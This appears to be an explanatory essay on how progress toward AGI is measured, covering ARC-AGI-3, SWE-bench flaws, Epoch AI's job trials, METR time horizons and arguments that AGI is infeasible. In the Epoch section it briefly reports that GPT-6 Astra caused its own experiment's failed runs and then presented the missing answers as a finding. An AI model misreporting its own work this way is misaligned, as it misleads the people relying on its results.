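ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, called environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win. It has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. An early level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require players to combine what they learned earlier. Most of the environments are private and deliberately differ from the public samples.

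The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If a fairly good human player finishes a level in h moves and the system takes a moves, the system earns

(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A system that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more than early ones. Squaring the ratio makes blind trial and error almost worthless.

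These are the main scores that companies' general-purpose models achieved on the semi-private set, 55 environments that the foundation keeps for testing them.

| 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| March | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| After the launch | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
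| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |

The GPT-5.5 result comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and both of Astra's come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In April, ARC Prize had published its data on human players in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, with the comment “We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt.” Less than five months later, a model had nearly completed the test.

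### Why Astra has two scores

Astra's two scores are for the same model and differ because of the harness, the software around the model. A reasoning model produces a long private chain of thought before each move. The standard harness discards this reasoning after the move and keeps only the notes the model wrote. The provider adapter preserves the reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history instead of letting it overflow.

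OpenAI had raised the problem in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness used at the time also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much text. OpenAI clearly stood to benefit from a higher score, but the foundation's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

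The foundation tested Astra at six reasoning settings. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. Even at the "none" setting, where there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, so the handling of the history probably matters too. Either way, Astra could work out the games but could not reliably write itself good enough notes.

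ARC Prize keeps the lower score because it thinks a real AGI should manage with the standard harness, which also treats every company's model alike. It had also seen a custom harness, built by researchers at Duke, raise Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but leave it at 0% on another. That harness included a good deal of human ingenuity about particular games, whereas the adapter uses only general features that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT.

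The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapter is fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players kept their memories between moves. Using the adapter also fits the view of Burnell and colleagues that testers should examine the whole system that people use. But the adapter's score is no evidence that Astra would still have a skill a month later, which is different from remembering a game while playing it.

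### Fewer moves than people

Astra, run with the adapter at the highest reasoning setting, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says that leading models, once they have figured out how a game works, generally play about as efficiently as people.

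The human baseline is easy to misread. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the environments, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each one finished it, not that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. If that is roughly right, Astra beat the average tester even with the standard harness. The baseline for each level is also the median among people who completed it, so players who gave up don't lower it.

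The comparison counts moves but not the reasoning before them, however long it takes. Astra's run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 environments. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they finished it. Astra was therefore "more efficient than people" in moves but not in money. Its price may fall quickly, and has no bearing on whether Astra can learn a game.

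More importantly, the ARC-AGI-3 score omits a system's experience from before the test. It counts only the moves the system makes in the game, whereas Chollet's formula divides by all of its relevant experience. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, its moves would look just as efficient, but the system would be less intelligent by Chollet's definition. Keeping the test games private makes such training harder, and human players have usually seen video games before too. But outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, which is the objection Bender raised in her debate with Bubeck.

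### What a perfect score leaves open

When ARC Prize launched the games, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. It repeated this after Astra's result, in the same week that OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite way to win, whereas a person starting a new job faces vague goals, colleagues who change their minds and problems that nobody designed to be solvable. Aguilera Briones adds that a definition built around one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class.

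ARC Prize describes its tests as measures of the gap that remains between AI and people, so it has a reason to build a new test whenever machines pass the old one, though this may look like moving the goalposts. On this view, failing a test is a reason to deny that a system is AGI, and passing it only removes that reason. The logic is fair, but the April remark about a “receipt” looks overconfident because the harness caused some of that spring's failures.

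Evidence is needed to show whether systems that do well at the games also do well at other tasks. Chollet wrote in 2019 that an ideal benchmark should establish such a link statistically, and admitted that ARC had not. He suggested that a machine able to solve ARC as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but he called the idea highly speculative and compared it with the hopes researchers once had for chess.

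Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, ran the kind of check that Chollet asked for, comparing models' results on the first two versions of ARC with their results elsewhere. Models that did better on ARC were not reliably better at practical tasks, such as picking out names in a text or answering programmers' questions, or on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The study came out before ARC-AGI-3, and votes are a doubtful measure of ability.

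Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of intelligence, and define it as a system's expected performance over a range of tasks. This again requires deciding how much each task counts, and that decision can change which model scores higher. Suppose that model A gets 90% of letters and 60% of spreadsheets right, and model B gets 75% and 85%. In an office where letters make up 70% of the work, A wins by 81% to 78%. In an office with the opposite mix, B wins by 82% to 69%. Each office can use its own figure, but neither figure measures the model's generality, because both depend on one office's mix of work and leave out all other tasks.

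### Leaked questions and broken tests

Tests of practical skills also have problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems, each based on a fault reported in public software. The model receives the report and the faulty code and has to write a repair, which hidden tests then check. From August 2024 companies used the results as a standard measure of their models' programming ability, and by early 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

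In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs, for instance because a new function lacked the exact name the test expected, which the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

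The 59.4% is a share of the problems that o3 had trouble with, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%, so a top score of 80.9% left little room for legitimate improvement.

OpenAI also found contamination, which means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. The problems and their repairs had been on the public web for years. When OpenAI prompted models to reproduce them, GPT-5.2 produced one repair from a fragment of the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of another repair when given only its reference number.

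The two faults can combine. Code for one problem, taken from the web framework Django, could pass only if it added a setting named “edit_only”, which the description did not call for. While working on the problem, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a setting of that name in about version 4.1. A programmer who had never seen the answer would probably have failed, even if their code met the description.

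OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, and the best score reached 80.3% within eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. A model that failed every broken task could not have scored much above 70%. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair would pass. On others, a model may have guessed or remembered requirements that the description left out.

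### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to break down once governments used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later generalized this into the usual version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) apply the law to AI benchmarks as part of a larger argument that AGI is impossible.

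A benchmark can go wrong this way even if no answers leak. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study by Singh and colleagues, which found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and luck typically shifts each score by 10 points either way. Even if every test is run fairly, the highest of the ten scores will average about 15 points above the true value.

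Contamination is also hard to rule out. According to Landgrebe and Smith, a review of 55 studies concluded that no detection method works consistently across different kinds of contamination and model access. This problem doesn't affect the 2026 proofs or private problems that an examiner writes after a model's training has ended.

### Is there one ability behind the scores?

If one underlying ability produced success on very different tests, we could learn more from a finite set of them than the museum argument implies. Psychologists make a similar argument about people. Krakauer found that one factor accounted for most of the variation in language models' scores, but it might only have reflected newer models beating older ones at everything.

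Krakauer tested that by removing the steady improvement over time from each benchmark and comparing how far each model stood above or below the trend. One factor still explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Krakauer also cites Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, in which one factor explained 66% of the variation. So models that do unusually well on one test for their release date tend to do well on the others.

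Krakauer then removed the general factor. In what remained, competition mathematics scores tended to rise and fall with scores on difficult science questions, and school arithmetic scores with those on short programming tasks, while scores in one pair tended to fall as scores in the other rose. Krakauer sees this as evidence of specialization, but some of the pattern follows from the calculation itself. If you measure five scores against something close to their own average, some have to be above it and others below. With five equal scores, the average correlation would be −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The negative correlations are therefore expected, though the pairings may still be real.

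A common factor in the scores could have several causes. One general ability might be responsible, but models also learn from much of the same text, and a company that spends more on training usually improves performance on all the tests at once. Either would produce the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac prefer to call what they found "achievement", because it looks more like accumulated knowledge than like skill at solving new problems. Chollet makes the same distinction, and four or five tests of school and university subjects can't show which of the two the common factor reflects.

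### What a bad test can show

A flawed benchmark doesn't show that a chatbot lacks the ability being tested, though critics often draw that conclusion. If a student saw the exam paper in advance, the mark is no evidence of whether the student knows chemistry, and the sensible response is to set a new exam.

Leaked answers and lax tests make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct work and harnesses that discard the model's reasoning make it look worse. OpenAI's audits found both kinds of flaw in the same benchmarks, so a critic who subtracts points for contamination also has to add some back for broken tests, and nobody knows how many. Landgrebe and Smith accept that not every high score is contaminated. They can fairly conclude that scores are weak evidence of capability, but whether the models have the capability remains an open question.

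The burden of proof is greater for someone who claims that a system has general ability, because that claim covers all the tasks a benchmark leaves out, and a few good scores don't support it. Someone who says the claim is unproven needs only to point out that those tasks haven't been tested. But a critic who says the system can't do them has made a claim that needs tests as well. The most direct tests give systems jobs that people are paid to do and have people in those jobs judge the results.

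## What can current systems still not do reliably?

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models jobs that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. It judged the results by the standard it applies to employees. The models did much of the work well, but Epoch would not have accepted any of the finished jobs from an employee.

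### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes three tasks that Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, gave to AI in February. One was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. A task counted as complete only if Ho would want to use the result, and the AI failed all three.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described a larger trial that October. The trial covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For each task, the researchers listed what they would look for in a colleague's work and scored each model by the share of the list it satisfied. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

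Both companies released stronger models in November, and Epoch tested those too, again grading by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analyzed a data center.

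Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But they scored 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, so the benchmarks did not capture that difference.

The models did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgment. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style. In November's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself is a weak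 safeguard.

People make all of these mistakes too. Scientists have mistaken faults in their equipment for discoveries, and few writers judge their own drafts well. Epoch's standard is also demanding. Most well-educated adults could not do these jobs either, so a model that falls short of an Epoch employee may still do better than an ordinary competent person.

The gap seems to be closing, though unevenly. Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. The comparison is rough because the tasks or the grading may have changed. Even a model that scores 82% may rarely complete a whole job. If a job has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the rest, it will meet all 20 in only about 2% of attempts. At 95% per requirement it would do so in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%. Real requirements are not independent,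 but the arithmetic helps explain why a model can improve for a long time while someone still has to check everything, and then become usable rather quickly. Epoch has seen this happen once, with a basic chart-making task. It dropped the task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Whole jobs for paying clients

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected the projects, which were worth about $144,000 in total and took people an average of 29 hours per project. An AI system gets the client's brief and files, a budget and up to 24 hours. Human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital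 Labor Automation*, they count a success only if the AI's work is at least as good, and they give no partial credit.

In October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the freelance projects. By November 10, 2026, Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. The center says the top score doubles every three months. That roughly matches the results so far, but a score of 41.3% can double only once more before it would pass 100%.

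Systems do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and collecting data. They do worst when many files must be consistent with each other, as in a set of building plans or a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side. They also often fail at programming jobs. In an early example from The Washington Post (2026), a system built a playable web game but left out the requested brewing theme. The index excludes manual work, conversations with clients and projects that run for months. It also uses the original freelancer's work as the standard, which another freelancer with the same brief would sometimes fail to meet.

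Current systems also have trouble with building plans in a test from Google DeepMind and the firm Artificial Analysis, described in Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026). Experts from 83 occupations helped prepare 200 tasks, each of which would take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. In one task, the system receives plans of five floors, cross-sections and drawings of the outside walls, and has to find the doors and windows that don't match. On the hardest criteria, Fable 5.2 met 56.6% of the requirements, Gemini 4 Carbon 54.3% and Opus 5.5 53%. These scores are too close to establish which system is best.

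As models improve, their mistakes get harder to see. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports on a 2026 test of 91 office tasks in which weaker models overlooked whole files or returned unusable documents. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from comparing several sources. Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, fully solved 3% of the tasks. Overworked junior staff make similar mistakes, which are hard to catch because the person checking has to repeat much of the work.

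Experienced users' impressions fit Epoch's grades. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick calls the new Claude "almost" AGI, by which he means AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He thinks it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

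### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures reliability by the length of task a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and records how long each successful attempt takes. It takes the geometric mean of those times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It then gives the same tasks to models, which have no time limit and fail only if they submit a wrong answer, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

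Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write it is

chance of success / chance of failure = (H / t)^k

where t is the time a person needs, k sets how steeply success falls off, and H is the time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. It means the model has an even chance of completing a job that takes a skilled person two hours, however quickly the model does it.

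Few employers would accept failure half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve through those two points has a slope, k, of about 0.8 and implies horizons of about nine minutes at 90% success and half a minute at 99%. The data can't support the 99% estimate, since a few faulty tasks could account for a 1% failure rate, but it shows how much a horizon depends on the success rate quoted.

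Time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, have grown very fast. GPT-2's was two seconds, and for several years the figure doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis, put the more recent growth at about tenfold a year. According to a forum user, tdko, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, at 14.5 hours, then cut this to 12 after finding a fault in its modeling. Estimates this long are uncertain because they rest on few tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more.

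People also succeed less often on longer tasks. Some of METR's human testers gave up, submitted wrong answers or ran out of time after eight hours, and METR excluded those attempts when it calculated task lengths. A model with an 80% horizon of four hours fails one in five four-hour tasks, but an average programmer would not always finish them either.

Horizons look much shorter inside the companies that build the models than on METR's benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of around nine minutes. For OpenAI, Naam gets 16 minutes, after raising the company's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. On METR's benchmark, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was four hours early in the year.

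Part of the difference comes from whose time is measured. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and Naam reports that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Sixteen minutes for an OpenAI researcher could therefore be as much as 160 minutes on METR's scale, which is still less than four hours. The rest may be because METR needs tasks that a program can mark, while a researcher's request can be vague or turn out to be impossible. The company figures are probably a better guide to how often a user will have to step in, but the benchmark is better for comparing models because they all get the same tasks.

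Another way to test reliability is to ask the same question several times. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and business analysis correctly on all five attempts. A model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score about the same, as would one that always answered five questions in eight correctly and always failed the other three. The second model would be much easier to work with, because users could learn which questions not to give it.

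### The uneven profile of GPT-5

Tests of whole jobs show that a system failed, but not which ability it lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues designed their definition of AGI to identify the missing abilities by scoring each of ten abilities out of 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
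| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Testers divide each ability into narrower skills, each worth a fixed number of points. Retrieval, for example, has six points for fluency, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible, and four for accuracy, which means not making things up. Both models got four points for fluency and none for accuracy. In vision, GPT-5 earned half the points for recognizing what is in a picture but none for visual reasoning, such as working out which flat shape folds into a cube. A model with that weakness would probably have trouble with building plans.

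The questions about lasting memory are ones colleagues or friends might ask each other, such as "What happened in the film I showed you last weekend?" or "Can you lay out this balance sheet in the format we agreed on earlier this week?"

The 2025 scores seem to be the latest from this method. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still relies on them, although stronger models have since replaced GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescored the same profile using averages that penalize unevenness. With abilities of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, but the geometric mean is 30 and the harmonic mean 18. On the paper's combined measure, GPT-5 falls from 57% to roughly 24%. Which average is right depends on whether a strong ability can make up for a weak one. In real jobs that varies, since a good memory can help an accountant who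 calculates slowly, but good spelling will not help one who can't add.

Aguilera Briones points out that the definition also doesn't specify the memory conditions for running a model, so testers must choose them. Their choice could change the score of zero. If the software around a chatbot saves notes from earlier conversations, the chatbot can look up last week's film, and testers must decide whether that counts as remembering.

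Not every educated person would score 100% either, since the sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. But hardly anyone without brain damage would score zero for storing memories, so this gap gets more attention than the others.

### Why don't models learn on the job?

A chatbot's parameters normally stay fixed after its release, so it can use what is in the current conversation but learns nothing lasting from it. A new employee who hears on Monday that a client hates pie charts will usually remember on Friday, but a chatbot will make another pie chart in a later conversation unless the software around it adds a note about this to the text it receives. The Lowdown Blog's *Why AI isn't close to automating* (2026) names poor visual understanding and this inability to learn from mistakes or remember feedback as the two main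 reasons the systems of that winter failed so many freelance jobs.

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model as it works, which researchers call continual learning. One difficulty is that a neural network may overwrite old knowledge with new. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and then taught it to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one as it learned to add two. Developers can reduce this problem by mixing old examples in with the new, but doing so for every user after every conversation is expensive. A company would also have to retest the changed model, since a user might have taught it something dangerous or false.

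Chatbots usually rely on notes to retain what they learn. Notes work well for facts, such as a user's dislike of pie charts, but less well for skills, which people often can't put into words either. GPT-6 Astra scored lower on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it had only its own notes to rely on, which shows the limits of this approach. Better notes and room for longer conversations have made this weakness matter less in practice, but no published test shows that it has been overcome. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index doesn't show this either, because each job there starts from scratch and lasts a day at most.

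Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Washington Post that the key question in the field was whether systems need minor tweaks or fundamental breakthroughs to do real work. Lasting memory still seems the gap most likely to require a breakthrough.

### Learning from little data

A child has heard roughly 100 million words by about age 13. Developers train large language models on 10 trillion tokens or more, around 100,000 times as much. Critics consider this need for data a shortcoming because many jobs provide few examples to learn from. A law firm may have handled only four disputes of a certain kind, but an experienced lawyer can learn a lot from them.

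The comparison with children is a little unfair to the models, because evolution shapes a child's brain before the child learns any language, and children also see, touch and ask questions. A trained model can also pick up a new task from very few examples within a conversation. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console, although there seemed to be no public instructions. It read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and wrote six games that all ran on the first try. Astra also needed fewer moves than the human baseline on most levels of the ARC games.

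The gap has narrowed a great deal where a model can draw on what it learned in pretraining, but it remains wide in pretraining itself. That may not matter to a company with a huge stock of text, but it is a more serious problem in fields with no comparable stock of data, such as bodily movement.

### Physical skill

The web has countless descriptions of how to unscrew a bottle cap, but very few records of how hard each finger presses. Robots also have to act in real time, and they can't undo a mistake such as dropping a glass. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI covers none of the six physical or sensory abilities in the psychological theory it draws on, which include touch and the control of movement.

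Language models have recently improved at controlling robots faster than many people expected. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also filmed real robots under the model's control solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture, and says the model can do robot tasks it was never explicitly trained for, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

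Anthropic chose what to film, and a simulated table is tidier than a real kitchen, so neither result shows that a model could make coffee in a stranger's house, as most adults can. Stephen Hawking's example suggests that weakness at physical tasks is only slight evidence against general intelligence, though it is strong evidence against the claim that machines can do most human work.

### “The Illusion of Thinking”

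Some alleged gaps are partly faults in the test. In June 2025, Apple researchers published “The Illusion of Thinking”, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

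Ordinary models matched or outperformed models trained to reason step by step on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but neither kind solved any of the hard ones. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write out less of their working, and they still failed at the Tower of Hanoi when given the method. Many critics took this as proof that the models only appeared to reason.

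Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a short paper that listed Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the Apple study had marked models down for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, and that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the output limit. When he asked for a program that would print the Hanoi moves, models did well. Researchers in Spain later repeated the experiments and found support for both sides. Models solved very large river-crossing puzzles as long as a solution existed, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves.

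A small error rate could cause much of that collapse. A solver who gets 99.9% of moves right will finish eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and fifteen disks practically never. Most people writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks by hand would also make a mistake. A current chatbot that can run code can instead write a program of a few lines, as a sensible person would, so these puzzles are no longer a good test of what the products can do.

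### Ten tasks and a bet

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet about some of the remaining gaps with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

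| Task | Who can do it now? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its twists and jokes, and answer questions about it | Most adults |
| Do the same with a new novel | Most adults who read novels |
| Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts | Competent writers |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Many people |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Lawyers |
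| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Hardly anyone |
| Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | A few authors |
| Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | A few screenwriters |
| Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | A few scientists |
| Turn any written mathematical proof into a form that software can check | Specialists, slowly |

AI has come closest on the last task, since Astra took 17 hours to translate a proof for one of the most famous problems in mathematics into Lean. The evidence on video games includes the ARC results and Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. On code, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build an operating system that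 starts up on a laptop, but "working" is a lower standard than "bug-free". The judges would also have to decide whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a scientific discovery, and whether Alpöge was too involved in it, because the bet allows little or no human involvement in the prize-worthy tasks.

Three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a major prize, and Brundage needs AI to do eight. Even if AI did the other seven, he would lose unless it also produced a book, a screenplay or a discovery of a kind very few people ever manage.

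## Is AGI impossible in principle?

Developers may close the gaps in current systems with more work, but some critics argue that no amount of work would produce AGI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was their forerunner. In a 1965 RAND Corporation report and his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that people rely on their bodies and on a trained sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody could turn these into explicit rules. He was right that the AI pioneers had promised far too much, but he was also scornful of chess programs, and one called Mac Hack beat him in 1967. Dreyfus mainly attacked programs with hand-written rules, so his arguments apply less directly to networks that learn from examples.

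Two newer arguments use mathematics and do apply to such networks. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and four colleagues argue that no one could train a system on data to behave like a human in a realistic amount of time. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that people will never have the mathematics to model a mind.

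### An engineer with perfect data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. Ingenia can collect error-free samples of human behavior, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can also use any machine-learning method at no cost, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The paper grants that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist, and Ingenia only has to find it.

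To state the task exactly, let s be a situation, written as a string of n bits. Let B be the set of all possible behaviors and B_s the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia needs a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behavior by guessing. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 100 possible behaviors, of which five are human-like, so guessing works 5% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², a program that produces human-like behavior 5.01% of the time is good enough. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

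Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million. A method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take a computer 40,000 years at a billion billion steps a second, and adding one to n would double that time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Ingenia's problem is intractable, and that any method would therefore need an astronomical amount of time or data for situations as complicated as those in real life.

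Their proof is a reduction, showing that a fast method for Ingenia's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives samples from an unknown source, each consisting of a string of bits, x, and a single bit, y. They are promised that either a short, fast program can predict y from x every time or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and they must determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for thousands of problems that almost all computer scientists believe have none.

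Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method, M. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Run M on the samples, treating each x as a situation and each y as the behavior that goes with it.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer “perfect” if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and “chance” if it doesn't.

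If a perfect program exists, M will find one that beats a coin toss, and otherwise it can't. Checking whether M's program beats a coin toss is therefore a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance that is almost always right. Since no fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance should exist, M can't exist either.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that building AGI this way is possible in principle but infeasible, and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. They expect any system built in the next few decades to be a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They argue that building a mind one ability at a time would not help, because a quick way to make the parts and put them together would be a quick way to make the whole.

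### Is human behavior an arbitrary puzzle?

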